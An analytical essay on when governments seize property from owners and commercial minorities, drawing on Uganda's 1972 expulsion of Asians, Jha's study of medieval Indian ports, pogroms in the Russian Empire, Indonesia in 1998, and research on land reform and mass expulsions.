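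Haber, Razo and Maurer argue that Mexican rulers protected chosen owners rather than property in general. Díaz gave favoured businessmen privileges that kept out competitors, and they shared the profits with politicians who could make trouble for him if he broke the deal. Powerful men sat on the boards of banks and companies. Attacking such a company also threatened their income, so its owners didn't need impartial courts. After the revolution, organized labour played a similar role in some industries, because a government that depended on the unions couldn't easily ruin their members' employers.

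Selective protection let rulers rob some owners while others went on producing. During the revolution, for instance, governments short of money plundered the banks. Customers paid higher prices under this arrangement because the favoured firms needed high profits to share. It also lasted only as long as the partners mattered. But it contradicts the idea that an economy needs secure property for everyone before anyone will invest.

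Output may have recovered while owners were still afraid, because someone who has already built a textile mill usually does better by running it than by leaving it idle. New investment is better evidence that owners felt safe, though even that could have come from people who had bought protection. Mexico shows that owners with powerful partners can ignore what happens to owners without them, but it doesn't show that unprotected owners felt safe.

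### A tax that is supposed to happen only once

Some economists have proposed a capital levy, a one-time tax on everyone's wealth, usually to pay off war debts. The levy is attractive because an unexpected tax can't discourage saving that people have already done. But it is hard to persuade people that the government won't tax their wealth again.

Suppose a government takes 20% of all wealth. Savers lose a fifth of what they had, but if they believe this will never happen again, a new investment pays as well as before. If they think there is a 5% chance of another such levy each year, they expect to lose 1% of their wealth a year. For someone earning a 4% return, this is like an extra 25% tax on income from capital. A government that has collected one levy with few bad consequences also has a reason to try again.

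In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, Eichengreen (1989) argues that a levy need not discourage saving if it responds to an emergency that people could anticipate, that outsiders can verify and that the government didn't cause. A great war might qualify, but a budget deficit wouldn't, because a government can run another one whenever it likes.

In Eichengreen's account, several European governments tried capital levies after the First World War, and most of these raised much less than planned. Parliaments took a long time to debate who should pay, which gave owners time to move their money abroad, hide it or organize against the tax. Germany let people pay its 1919 levy over decades, and inflation then destroyed most of the value of the payments. Eichengreen's main exception is Japan after the Second World War, where a levy raised a great deal of money. Japan was under American occupation,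 so ordinary democratic politics could do little to delay the levy.

These levies are limited evidence on whether owners stay afraid after a levy, because most of them failed before owners could learn much from them. They do show that slow, open lawmaking protects owners whose wealth can be moved abroad, though it protects landowners less. Japan did take a large share of people's wealth, and they still saved and invested heavily in the following decades. This fits the idea that owners don't expect a levy to be repeated when it follows a national catastrophe, but so much else changed in Japan that it is hard to be sure.

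### When other owners take fright

Other owners probably judge a seizure by whether the reason for it could apply to them. If a government takes a brewery because it wants the money, every brewer and baker should worry. If it takes the brewery because the brewer belongs to a despised religion, bakers outside that religion may feel safe, and may even hope to buy the brewery cheaply.

After the Glorious Revolution, William's government confiscated the Irish estates of many of James's supporters. The historian J. G. Simms estimated that the Catholic share of Irish land fell from about 22% in 1688 to about 14% in 1703. In those same years, investors in London founded the Bank of England and lent William's government far more than any earlier king could borrow. They could see that it took land from Catholic rebels, and they were mostly Protestants who supported the government. The seizures may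 even have reassured them, since the return of James would have threatened their loans.

A fixed boundary between the groups makes this possible. A Protestant moneylender was unlikely to become an Irish Catholic landowner. People just outside the category of "the rich" have more to worry about, because a government that starts by taking fortunes above a million can easily lower the limit the next year. Shopkeepers therefore have a reason to defend millionaires they dislike, but less reason to defend a foreign trading minority, even one poorer than the millionaires.

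A ruler can also lose less by taking everything from a whole group than by taking a little. In the example with 20 estates, seizing one loses him money because the other 19 owners invest less. If he seizes all 20 at once, only people who own other things might invest less in response. If they are sure they belong to a different category, he may lose very little.

People's fear that their own property will be taken next is likely to protect an easily identified minority less than it protects rich people whom the majority regards as its own. Such a minority is safer if its members hold property under the same kind of legal title as everyone else and own shares in the same companies, because it is then harder for a government to rob them without also robbing people it needs.

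## Did being economically useful protect commercial minorities?

Mobs and governments have repeatedly attacked minorities that run shops, lend money or find buyers for crops, even though these services give the majority a reason to spare them. Examples include Jews in Europe, the Chinese in Indonesia, Greeks and Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and Igbos in Nigeria. Sociologists call such groups middleman minorities because they concentrate in trade, moneylending or brokerage between other groups.

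Two explanations for hostility toward trading minorities attribute it to the same work that makes them useful. In 1973 the sociologist Edna Bonacich argued that many of these minorities began as migrants who meant to go home, so they chose businesses they could sell quickly, saved hard and dealt mostly with one another. This made them tough competitors, and their customers and rivals came to resent them. The hostility then gave them more reason to stick together and keep their wealth movable. Other writers stress that people often regard trading and lending as parasitic.

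Economists tend to expect more peace between groups whose jobs are complementary, meaning that each group supplies something the other needs and can't easily provide for itself. Uganda is hard to reconcile with this expectation, because its government expelled people who ran most of its trade.

### How Asians came to run Uganda's trade

In the 1890s the British brought about 32,000 labourers from India to East Africa to build the Uganda Railway. Most of the survivors went home, and 6,724 stayed in the region. Many more Indians came on their own as traders, clerks and craftsmen. The British, who ruled Uganda from 1894 to 1962, wanted them to fill the positions between European officials and African farmers. The colonial government spent more on educating Asians than Africans, kept the races apart, and set tariffs that suited Asian traders.

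By the early 1970s about 80,000 people of South Asian descent lived in Uganda, less than 1% of the population. One press estimate put their share of national income at a fifth. They dominated wholesale and retail trade and owned many of the factories and both big sugar works, though many were tailors or clerks with little property.

Africans who wanted to trade had been trying to break this hold for years. In 1959 activists in the kingdom of Buganda organized a boycott of Asian shops. After independence, Milton Obote's government adopted a policy of "Africanisation", and in 1969 it introduced work permits and trading licences that restricted non-citizens. These rules made citizenship valuable. About 23,000 Asians had obtained it and more than 12,000 others had applied and were waiting, while up to 50,000 held British passports.

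Keeping a British passport was a sensible precaution for a family that feared it might have to leave, but it also made the family easier to treat as foreign. Poorer foreigners could be expelled too. In 1969 and 1970 Obote's government threw out about 30,000 Kenyans, many of them labourers.

### Ninety days

Idi Amin, the army commander who overthrew Obote in early 1971, ordered a census of Asians that October. In December he called their leaders to a conference, where he praised their contribution to the economy and accused some of them of disloyalty, keeping to themselves and cheating. He promised to respect citizenship already granted but cancelled all pending applications.

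On 4 August 1972 Amin announced that Britain must take responsibility for its Asian subjects in Uganda, who had 90 days to leave. Five days later he added citizens of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. On 19 August he seemed to include Asians who were Ugandan citizens, then exempted them after protests from abroad. Most of these citizens left anyway because soldiers were robbing and beating Asians with impunity. The government also exempted some professions, which suggests that officials knew Uganda needed them, but it later withdrew those exemptions.

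Amin's motives are still unclear. Some former supporters said that God had told him in a dream to expel the Asians, and that he wanted revenge on Britain for refusing him arms. In public he said he was giving ordinary Ugandans control of their economy. He had never won an election, so Uganda doesn't fit neatly with Amy Chua's argument that democracy turns poor majorities against market-dominant minorities.

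The owners could keep very little. The government restricted sales and transfers of Asian businesses, and let departing Asians take only about $120 and 220 kilograms of belongings. Soldiers stopped many on the road and took even that. They also raped women and held men for ransom. The refugees did take their human capital with them. Britain took 27,200 of them, and about 6,000 settled in Leicester, although the city had advertised in Ugandan newspapers to discourage them from coming.

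Foreign governments did more to resettle the victims than to protect their property. Britain froze a loan of £10.4 million, and India threatened dire consequences. Amin ignored both, and India took no action.

A military committee gave out most of the property, which included about 5,655 firms, farms, ranches and estates, as well as cars and houses. Individuals received 5,443 of the businesses. Some were established African businessmen, but most were soldiers and officials. The state-owned Uganda Development Corporation received some of the largest companies but soon found that it lacked the managers and technicians to run them. Amin depended on the army and had rewarded the people best placed to overthrow him. Uganda seems to fit the models of seizure described earlier, in which a few well-connected people can gain even when the country loses.

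### What the expulsion cost

Uganda's economy grew fast in the 1960s, but its gross domestic product fell by 5% between 1972 and 1975. If the population was growing by about 3% a year, income per head fell by roughly 13%. Real wages fell by about 90% in less than a decade. Results varied widely between industries, and the crop figures below are approximate.

| Industry | Who ran it before the expulsion | What had happened by about 1980 |
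|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Largely Asian owners | Output fell from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979 |
| Sugar | Two Asian family firms | Output fell from about 140,000 tonnes a year to almost nothing |
| Cotton | African growers, with Asian and cooperative ginneries | Output fell by more than four fifths |
| Copper | A mine under Canadian management | Production was ending |
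| Coffee | African smallholders, selling through the state | Output fell much less, and smugglers took part of the crop |

The results for sugar and manufacturing fit the explanation that losing the owners caused the damage. Coffee fits too, because most of its growers stayed. But the copper mine also failed, even though it had no Asian owners to lose.

Much else went wrong in Uganda in those years. In *Disciplining Citizens and Commodities*, Donovan blames a combination of "domestic misrule and international turbulence". Amin had already cited rising prices when he seized power in 1971, before he expelled anyone. Oil later became more expensive, the East African Community linking Uganda with Kenya and Tanzania collapsed, and a war with Tanzania ended Amin's rule in 1979. His security forces murdered tens of thousands of people. The government fixed prices below market levels, so traders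 hoarded or smuggled goods.

In 1975 Amin set up an Economic Crimes Tribunal to punish this, and Donovan describes one of its cases. Two plain-clothes policemen in the town of Jinja paid a young shop assistant ten shillings for a loaf whose legal price was 3.40 shillings, then arrested her. The officer presiding over the assistant's trial marched the court to the shop, seized the owner's property and cancelled the owner's licence, although the owner had been away that day. The new African shopkeepers were hardly more secure than the Asians they had replaced. People with friends in the army or government could still get sugar and milk, and other Ugandans called those who grew rich this way *mafuta mingi*.

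Kenya faced the same oil prices and its economy kept growing through the 1970s, so events abroad can't explain most of Uganda's collapse. The effects of the expulsion are much harder to separate from those of the misrule. The years up to 1975 are the best evidence for doing so, because they come before the war and the worst of the decay. The loss of managers probably did real harm, as it did to German firms that removed their Jewish managers in the 1930s. But many of the factories given to soldiers would have failed even if every Asian engineer had stayed.

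By a rough calculation, most Ugandans could have gained little from the expulsion. Assuming 5% annual growth without it, the economy was about 18% smaller by 1975 than it would have been. Asians had earned perhaps 20% of national income. So even if everyone else had shared the spoils equally, they would have been only slightly better off than without the expulsion, and the losses were still growing. The spoils mostly went to a few thousand people, so the majority almost certainly lost.

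No one should rely on the claim that Asians paid 90% of Uganda's taxes, which would make the loss look even larger, until someone produces tax accounts to support it. Journalists and others often repeat it without such accounts, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that Asians earned a fifth of national income. If the government collected 15% of national income in tax, paying 90% of that would have cost Asians two thirds of their income. African farmers also paid a good deal through state levies on coffee and cotton. The 90% figure may be a garbled estimate of the customs and sales taxes that Asian firms collected from customers of every race.

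### Getting the property back

Uganda began to reverse the seizures after Amin fell. Obote returned to power in 1980, and in 1982 his government passed a law that let former owners reclaim their property. The Madhvani family came back to run its former sugar works at Kakira in partnership with the state. But civil war and slow officials held up most other claims.

Yoweri Museveni, who took power in 1986, wanted investment and needed loans from donors who were pressing him to return the property. During the 1990s his government invited the expelled families back and returned thousands of buildings and businesses. Few moved back for good. Many had built new lives in Britain or Canada, and some sold what they had recovered. Restitution harmed tenants and people who had since bought the property, and Ugandans were still arguing decades later over who owned particular buildings.

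The Asians' usefulness eventually helped them, because a government that wanted their money and skills had a reason to repair the damage. But an owner who was 50 in 1972 was about 70 by the time of the main returns, and nobody repaid the income he had lost in between.

### When usefulness ought to protect

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the economist Saumitra Jha tries to specify when being useful keeps a minority safe. Jha starts with a model of a town of locals and outsiders, in which the outsiders have contacts elsewhere and can leave more easily. In each period, everyone decides whether to stay, whether to produce something to sell, and whether to attack anyone.

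If outsiders sell the same things as locals, a strong local who attacks an outsider can take his property and may also frighten away a competitor. If outsiders sell something that locals need and can't make, driving them out makes it more expensive for locals. Peace can then last, but Jha argues that usefulness alone isn't enough.

To protect a minority, the service it provides must also be hard to copy, or locals will learn to provide it and stop needing the outsiders. It must be hard to seize, which rules out services that depend mainly on land or machines. The minority and the majority must also share the gains. A small group with no competitors can charge high prices and become visibly rich, which makes robbing it more tempting, especially in a crisis, when people care less about the future.

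Suppose a group of traders brings a town benefits worth 4 a year, and their goods and money are worth 50. If the town's strong men have a discount factor of 0.95, they value the traders' future services at 80 and leave them alone. If a famine lowers the discount factor to 0.90, those services are worth only 40 to them, and they rob the traders. Now suppose competition among the traders has lowered their prices, so that the town gets 6 a year and there is only 30 to steal. Even during the famine, the traders' future services are worth 60, so the strong men gain more by leaving them alone.

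*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, Rocking Our Priors' interview with Jha, makes explicit that the minority's ability to leave also matters. People who can stop work or go elsewhere can make an attack harmful to the attackers, but only if the attackers want them to stay.

### Muslim traders in Indian ports

Jha's main evidence comes from the ports of medieval India. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean, because the pilgrimage to Mecca had created a huge textile market that only Muslims could enter. Hindus couldn't copy or steal the Muslims' trading network. But any Muslim, even a recent convert, could join it, so Muslim merchants competed with one another and Hindus got better prices.

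Local rulers seem to have recognized how valuable the traders were. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath and killed many people there. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple nevertheless granted some of its land to a Muslim merchant from Hormuz so he could settle in the nearby port. In 1528 a Muslim cleric wrote that non-Muslim rulers in the ports of Malabar, in south-west India, treated Muslims well. Muslims were less than a tenth of the population there.

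To test the theory, Jha compared 59 of these ports with other Indian towns to see whether the ports were still more peaceful long after Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on the trade. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the old ports had a riot between Hindus and Muslims, compared with 42% of the other towns. After allowing for geography and earlier history, he found that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have any. From 1950 to 1995 they still had about half as many.

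To test whether Muslim traders had simply chosen towns that were already tolerant, Jha compared ports with natural harbours to similar towns without them, since a sheltered inlet attracted medieval ships but shouldn't make people more tolerant. The ports were still more peaceful. Some other comparisons also favour his explanation. Ports that had silted up and lost their shipping stayed peaceful, whereas modern ports without a medieval past were no more peaceful than other towns. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins, and where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for the court's business, had nearly twice as many riots. One comparison supports it less clearly, since only 17% of towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports had a riot.

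Jha thinks the old trade left behind habits and organizations that kept the peace. The Bohras of Surat, a Muslim trading community descended from Hindu converts, still specialize in businesses that many Hindus avoid, and pay for clinics that serve non-Bohras too. These arrangements mattered most where politicians had little reason to protect Muslims.

This is some of the best evidence that complementarity can protect a minority, but it concerns riots, not expropriation. A mob burns some shops in one town, while a government like Amin's can take a minority's shops across the whole country within three months. Good relations with neighbours may reduce the risk of riots without doing much to stop a government.

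### When the majority learns to lend

German history offers a test of what happens when a minority's service becomes easier to copy. In the Middle Ages the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but allowed Jews to do so. Jews were also better educated on average, and moneylending became their most important occupation in Germany. Some Christians also lent money, but had to disguise the interest or obtain special privileges. After 1517 Protestant areas tolerated lending by Christians, and Martin Luther urged his followers to build schools. Jews lost much of their advantage in those areas but kept it in Catholic ones.

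Becker and Pascali's *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (2018) tracks 1,298 German cities from 1300 to 1700 and records whether people killed or expelled Jews there in each century. This happened in 13% of the observations. Before the Reformation, such attacks were more common in cities that stayed Catholic, but afterwards they became more common in Protestant ones. Jews lived in about the same proportion of Catholic and Protestant cities throughout, so where they settled doesn't explain the change.

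Luther's preaching could have caused a shift on its own, since he called for burning synagogues and expelling Jews from the country, but it does not seem to explain all of this shift. The shift was larger in trading cities, and cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation largely account for it. Becker and Pascali also found a larger shift in areas with Calvinist rulers, although Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther and more willing to accept interest. If preaching were the only cause, one would expect a smaller shift there.

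The study has no direct measure of how much Protestants and Jews competed just after the Reformation. Its closest evidence is a Prussian census from 1882, more than three centuries later, which shows that Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant counties than in Catholic ones. The study's explanation is still persuasive because it accounts for differences between cities that sermons alone don't explain.

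German Jews weren't safe even when nobody could replace them. Rulers often expelled them and invited them back a few years later. Rulers lose less by expelling lenders they can recall later. They also sometimes let poorer townspeople attack Jews so that Jews would pay more for protection.

### Creditors in a crisis

The pogroms of the Russian Empire show how a useful minority can become a target without facing new competition. Jews there had to live in the Pale of Settlement, a region covering much of present-day Ukraine, Belarus, Poland and Lithuania, and most of them couldn't farm. In 1897 they were 11% of the Pale's population, but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders. They were not a rich elite, and many were very poor.

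*Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) divides the Pale into 576 squares, each half a degree across, and records every known pogrom from 1800 to 1927. In an average year, the chance of a pogrom in a given square was about 0.5%. Bad harvests didn't raise it when politics was calm, and even the great famine of 1891 did not set off a wave of violence. But during wars, revolutions or the aftermath of an assassination, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8 points.

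The risk of a pogrom depended heavily on Jews' occupations. When political turmoil, a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the chance of a pogrom was about zero in a grid square with no Jewish moneylenders and the lowest share of Jewish grain traders. It was 12.5% where Jews did all the lending and grain trading. Jews who sold other goods didn't face this extra danger.

Grosfeld and her co-authors explain this through debt. In ordinary times, a moneylender would let a peasant with a failed crop pay later, in effect insuring him against bad harvests, because he expected to do business with him for years. During political turmoil, neither could count on this. The peasant might soon be conscripted or lose his land, so the moneylender wanted his money back at once, and the peasant couldn't pay. Grain traders stopped giving credit for the same reason.

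This fits the evidence better than the idea that people blamed Jews for every misfortune, which would have put Jewish tailors in as much danger as Jewish lenders. Weak policing doesn't fully explain the violence either, because before 1917 the state could and usually did punish rioters. Grosfeld and colleagues had no natural experiment that determined where Jews became lenders, but their results held when they allowed for older hostility, using the sites of attacks before 1800 and the places where publishers had printed antisemitic books. Their explanation is about when and where hatred of Jews turned into violence, and they don't deny that the hatred was widespread.

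The findings also show a weakness in lending as a form of protection. Peasants need a loan before the harvest, and by the time they are angry with the moneylender, they have already received it. They can't seize his judgement or contacts, but they can escape the debt by driving him away or destroying his records. In 1875, villagers in the Deccan region of India attacked moneylenders and burned the records of their debts.

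### Why Uganda's Asians were not safe

Uganda's Asians met some of Jha's conditions, since farmers relied on them to buy crops and sell imported goods. But African shopkeepers and would-be manufacturers saw them as competitors, and Obote's licensing rules were meant to help these groups. A minority can therefore complement most of the population economically and still have determined rivals within it.

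The Asians' work was also harder to copy than Amin's government thought. A new owner could take over a shop and its stock within a day, but he didn't inherit the suppliers' trust or know which customers paid their debts. Amin said the Asians "only milked the cow, but they did not feed it." Someone who believes this will see no danger in replacing them, so a minority's usefulness protects it only if those in power recognize it.

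Ugandan Asians' property was very easy to seize. Owners couldn't take factories, houses and sugar estates out of the country, and the 90-day deadline and restrictions on sales stopped them from exchanging these for assets they could take. Jha thinks the biggest failure was in sharing the gains. Unlike the pilgrimage trade, East African business ran on family and community ties, which kept outsiders from joining and competing. Separate schools and hospitals made the division more visible.

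The Ismailis, Muslims who follow the Aga Khan, are a difficult case for this argument. Jha says they had unusually good relations in East Africa because they refused to bribe politicians and paid for services that other people could use. Amin expelled them too, in 1972. The Aga Khan called his acquaintance Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, and Canada took in thousands of them. Their generosity towards the public may have won them goodwill, but the Aga Khan's connection to Trudeau helped them more during the expulsion.

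Jha's conditions concern people who weigh what they can take now against what they will lose later. Amin had come to power in a coup and could easily lose it in another, so the army's loyalty next month mattered more to him than industrial output in ten years. Asians couldn't deter him by threatening to leave, because he wanted them to leave.

### Kenya's slower pressure

Kenya had a larger Asian minority with a similar history and hold on trade, and its government also wanted Africans to take over that trade. From 1967 it required non-citizens to have work permits, barred them from trading in certain places and goods, and later ordered many non-citizen shopkeepers to close or sell. The Asian population fell from about 177,000 in 1962 to 139,000 in 1969 and 79,000 in 1979.

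Many families lost their livelihoods under these measures, and people who have to sell by a deadline rarely get a good price. But the families could sell, and they had years to train successors or move money abroad. Asians who had become citizens mostly kept their firms, and some moved from shopkeeping into manufacturing. Because the buyers had paid for their shops, they probably had more reason to run them carefully than Ugandan soldiers did.

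Kenya's Asians weren't more useful than Uganda's, so usefulness can't explain why Kenya's were treated better. Kenya's leaders had long expected to stay in office, and many owned farms and companies themselves. Kenya also relied heavily on foreign investors, and an open seizure would have alarmed them. Rich Asians could take politicians as partners or pay them for protection, much as favoured businessmen had done in Mexico under Díaz.

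According to Jha, a ruler who sells protection to a minority has a reason to permit an occasional attack, to remind them why they are paying. When part of Kenya's air force tried to overthrow the government in August 1982, crowds looted Asian shops across Nairobi. The coup failed within a day, and most of the owners reopened. Nobody has shown that Kenya's rulers deliberately permitted attacks for the reason Jha describes.

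## Does majority rule make a rich ethnic minority less safe?

Idi Amin had never won an election, but Amy Chua thinks elections can also put a rich minority in great danger. In *World on Fire* (2003), she argued that many poor countries had adopted free markets and democracy at about the same time, and that the combination turns people against market-dominant minorities.

### Chua's argument

When a government opens up its economy, people who already have capital, schooling and contacts abroad usually gain the most. In much of the developing world, many of them belong to one ethnic minority, such as the Chinese in Southeast Asia or the Lebanese in West Africa. The majority may also become richer, but it sees the minority pulling further ahead.

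Elections then give power to the majority. *Democracy, Markets, and Doomsaying*, a review of the book, describes how politicians compete for support by drawing attention to the wealth gap. Voters may believe them even when they lie. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin (2007), in *World on Fire?*, connect this to a model by the economist Edward Glaeser, in which people check a hateful story only if they have some reason to learn the truth. Someone who does business with the minority has a reason, because believing a false story could lose them money, but someone who speaks a different language and never deals with the minority has almost none.

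Chua expects one of three results. The majority may attack markets, for instance by nationalizing the minority's companies or seizing its land, as Zimbabwe did. A ruler allied with the minority may attack democracy to protect his rich friends and share their profits. Or people may attack the minority itself, in anything from riots to genocide.

These results are so different that few cases could count against the theory. An elected government that robs a minority supports Chua, but so does a dictator who protects one. The clearest counterexample would be a country with a rich minority, free markets and free elections that stayed peaceful for decades. Another review, The American Prospect's *World on Fire*, criticized Chua for relying too much on anecdotes, but said she might be right about the crudest kind of majority rule, in which the constitution doesn't protect minorities.

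### Indonesia before and after 1998

Indonesia is one of Chua's main examples. General Suharto, who ruled from the mid-1960s until 1998, let a few Chinese businessmen become very rich. One of them, Liem Sioe Liong, had supplied Suharto's troops in the 1950s and later gained control of nearly all the country's flour milling. Two of Suharto's children owned 30% of Liem's bank. A tycoon from a small and unpopular minority was a convenient partner for Suharto because the tycoon could never compete with him for power.

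Most Chinese Indonesians were not tycoons, and Suharto's government treated them much worse. It closed Chinese-language schools, banned public celebrations of Chinese festivals and pressured them to take Indonesian-sounding names.

In 1997 a financial crisis spread across Asia, and the Indonesian currency lost most of its value. Prices soared, and early in 1998 crowds attacked Chinese shops in several small towns. On 12 May security forces in Jakarta shot dead four students who were protesting against Suharto. Over the next three days crowds looted and burned Chinese shops and homes, and men raped Chinese women. More than 1,000 people died, most of them poor Indonesians trapped in burning shopping centres. Soldiers often stood by, and an official inquiry suspected that some had helped stir up the violence. Suharto resigned on 21 May.

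Tens of thousands of Chinese Indonesians fled abroad, at least for a while. Estimates of the money that left the country range from about $20 billion to $100 billion or more, but much of it left because the currency was falling, and not all of it belonged to Chinese owners. The economy shrank by about 13% that year, mainly because of the financial crisis, so it is hard to say how much economic damage the riots did.

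Suharto was still president during the riots of May 1998, and Indonesians didn't vote in a free election until June 1999. These dates don't fit well with Chua's account, as Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin retell it, in which Suharto's regime held down hostility towards the Chinese and it erupted after Indonesia became more democratic. The riots are better evidence that a minority is in danger when a dictatorship is collapsing. Chua may still be right that Suharto's friendship with the tycoons made people angrier with the Chinese in general.

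Elected governments then removed many of the anti-Chinese rules. In 2000 President Abdurrahman Wahid lifted the ban on celebrating Chinese festivals in public, and his successor made Chinese New Year a national holiday. A new citizenship law in 2006 ended much of the remaining legal discrimination. Since the 1998 riots, Indonesia has had no anti-Chinese riot on that scale.

The state did take over Liem's bank after depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and his family handed over shares in about a hundred companies to repay emergency loans. But this was debt collection, and taxpayers still lost heavily on the loans. The family kept a large food business and remained among the richest in the country.

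Politicians can still win votes by attacking Chinese Indonesians. In 2017 Jakarta's governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, a Christian of Chinese descent, lost an election after huge crowds of protesters accused him of insulting Islam, and a court then sent him to prison for blasphemy. But nobody seized Chinese businesses as a result. Indonesia since 1999 is fairly close to a counterexample to Chua's theory.

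### The claim that the Chinese owned 70% of the wealth

Chua writes that Chinese Indonesians made up 3% of the population and controlled around 70% of the private economy. Other writers often turn this into a claim that Chinese Indonesians owned 70% of the country's private wealth. If that were true, the average Chinese Indonesian would have been about 75 times as rich as the average other Indonesian.

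The figure seems to come from estimates of who controlled large companies. In 1995, Australia's foreign ministry published a well-known estimate that ethnic Chinese controlled 73% of the stock market by value, excluding state-owned and foreign companies. But a family can control a company while owning only part of it, and most Indonesian wealth was outside the stock market, in land, houses and small businesses.

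Suppose listed private companies made up a fifth of all private wealth, and the controlling families owned half of the shares. Then controlling 73% of these companies would mean owning about 7% of private wealth (0.73 × 0.2 × 0.5). Chinese Indonesians owned many other things, so their real share was probably a good deal higher, but the stock market figure doesn't show that it was near 70%. The exaggeration matters because people who believe that a minority owns most of the country will expect to gain a lot by robbing that minority.

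### Testing the argument across countries

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin tested Chua's argument on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003. They asked whether violence increased when a country with a market-dominant minority became more democratic, more open to the world economy, or both. They compared each country with itself at other times to avoid confusing the effect of democracy with lasting differences between countries.

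Deciding which countries have such a minority is hard. Chua's book yields a list of 53 countries that do and 45 that don't. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin mainly used a separate database on minorities, which matched her list for only 66 of those 98 countries. In nearly all of the other 32, only Chua saw a market-dominant minority. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin got much the same results with either list.

They found no worldwide effect. In countries with a market-dominant minority, neither democracy nor globalization was associated with more violence, alone or together. Oddly, democracy was associated with more violence in countries that had no such minority and were open enough to the world economy.

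In Sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, democracy was associated with more violence in countries that had a market-dominant minority, especially the more globalized ones, and with less violence in countries that had none. *Democracy, globalization and ethnic violence* (2013), the published version of the study, reports the same difference between Africa and the world, which Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin couldn't explain. One possible explanation is that many African countries were holding their first competitive elections in decades.

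The study can't show whether democracy makes a rich minority's property less safe. Its measure of violence is experts' ratings of ethnic tension multiplied by their ratings of internal conflict, so a war between two poor groups raises a country's score just as attacks on rich shopkeepers would. If the government instead confiscated the shops by law, without violence, the score might hardly change.

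### Why dictators take more land

Land reform is better evidence about property, because it usually means that a government takes land from some people and gives it to others. The political scientist Michael Albertus found that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies, and he has tried to explain why.

Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, argues that redistribution is likely when rulers don't depend on landowners and few institutions can stop them. Taking the land helps such rulers by weakening rich rivals who might help to overthrow them and by showing their supporters that they won't change sides. An elected president may also want land reform but fail because the legislature refuses to fund it, landowners' friends in the bureaucracy delay it or judges strike it down. Albertus therefore expects more land reform in democracies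 where a bare majority can act freely than in those with many checks and balances.

Peru had a government of this kind after the army seized power in 1968. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (Albertus, 2022) examines all 15,000 land expropriations the government carried out by 1980. The expropriations broke the old landed elite, and the land went mostly to the better-off rural workers, who would have been the most able to organize resistance if the government had left them out.

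But a dictator who depends on landowners has good reason to protect them. So redistribution in Latin America varied more among dictatorships than among democracies.

Most of these landowners did not belong to an ethnic minority, so the evidence may not fully apply to those who do. Estonia and Latvia show that an elected majority can take a rich ethnic minority's land too. After the First World War, ethnic Germans were under 2% of Estonia's population, but their large estates covered more than half of its land. An elected assembly expropriated nearly all of the estates in 1919, and the owners later received little compensation. Latvia did much the same in 1920 and paid nothing. Although both new countries were democracies, they met Albertus's two conditions, since their assemblies faced few checks and had few members who would defend the German landlords.

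### How common are land reform and expulsion?

More than a third of the world's countries redistributed land in the twentieth century, according to *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* (Albertus 2015). Outside Latin America, it counts 54 episodes in 45 countries since 1900. More than 80% of them happened where rulers had split from landowners and faced few constraints, and most of the others were minor. In Latin America, governments redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008, more than twice the area of France, according to an estimate by Albertus cited in *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues 2022). Large landowners have therefore faced a substantial risk of losing land, though some of these reforms took little.

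Mass expulsions have affected many other kinds of people. The political scientist Meghan Garrity defines a mass expulsion as a policy of removing an ethnic, racial, religious or national group without considering individual cases or letting people return. *Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset* (Garrity 2022) counts 139 between 1900 and 2020, affecting more than 30 million people. In a 2022 article for Good Authority, she puts the average for the last 50 years at 1.56 a year. With about 170 countries, that is about one per country every 110 years.

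But some governments expelled people repeatedly, and many of those people were poor. Angola, for example, expelled Congolese migrants four times between 2003 and 2018. Most countries also have several minorities, so the average risk to any one minority is lower. To work out the risk to rich minorities, someone would also have to count the rich minorities that no government expelled.

These counts also miss much of what can happen to a rich minority. Indonesia in 1998 wouldn't qualify as a mass expulsion, because the government didn't order anyone to leave. Expropriation without expulsion is probably more common than either count suggests, but no comparable count covers every minority whose businesses or bank accounts the state took.

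Garrity also sorts expulsions by the type of government. Anocracies, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, carried out the most.

| Type of government | Share of expulsions | Share of all governments (invented) | Expulsion rate compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anocracy | 46% | 30% | 1.5 times |
| Authoritarian | 37% | 40% | 0.9 times |
| Democratic | 17% | 30% | 0.6 times |

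The comparison depends on how common each type of government was over the period. With the invented shares in the table, an anocracy would be almost three times as likely as a democracy to expel people in a given year. If anocracies had been 46% of all governments, they would be no more likely than the average government to do so. The democracies that expelled people include the United States, which expelled Mexicans and Mexican Americans in the 1930s and 1950s.

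### What holds governments back

Many governments that have a motive for expelling a minority never do it. Garrity (2022), in *Disorderly And Inhumane*, compares four pairs of governments with similar motives, where one government in each pair expelled people and the other didn't. She concludes that the main differences were the government's allies, the state the minority regarded as its homeland, and the wider international community.

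Outsiders don't always restrain a government, though. *Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?* (Garrity 2023) describes how the great powers once promoted expulsion to prevent wars. Greece and Turkey agreed in 1923 to a compulsory exchange of about 1.5 million people, and in 1945 the Allies authorized the removal of at least nine million Germans from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Treaties have since banned mass expulsion, but hardly anyone enforces them. When Nigeria expelled more than two million West African migrants in 1983, neighbouring governments said little, partly because several had done the same.

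Foreign protection depends on whether another government has both the power to stop an expulsion and a reason to use it. Citizenship gives only limited protection. Garrity finds that governments since 1950 have rarely expelled citizens alone but have often removed them along with foreigners of the same ethnicity and presented the removals as immigration policy.

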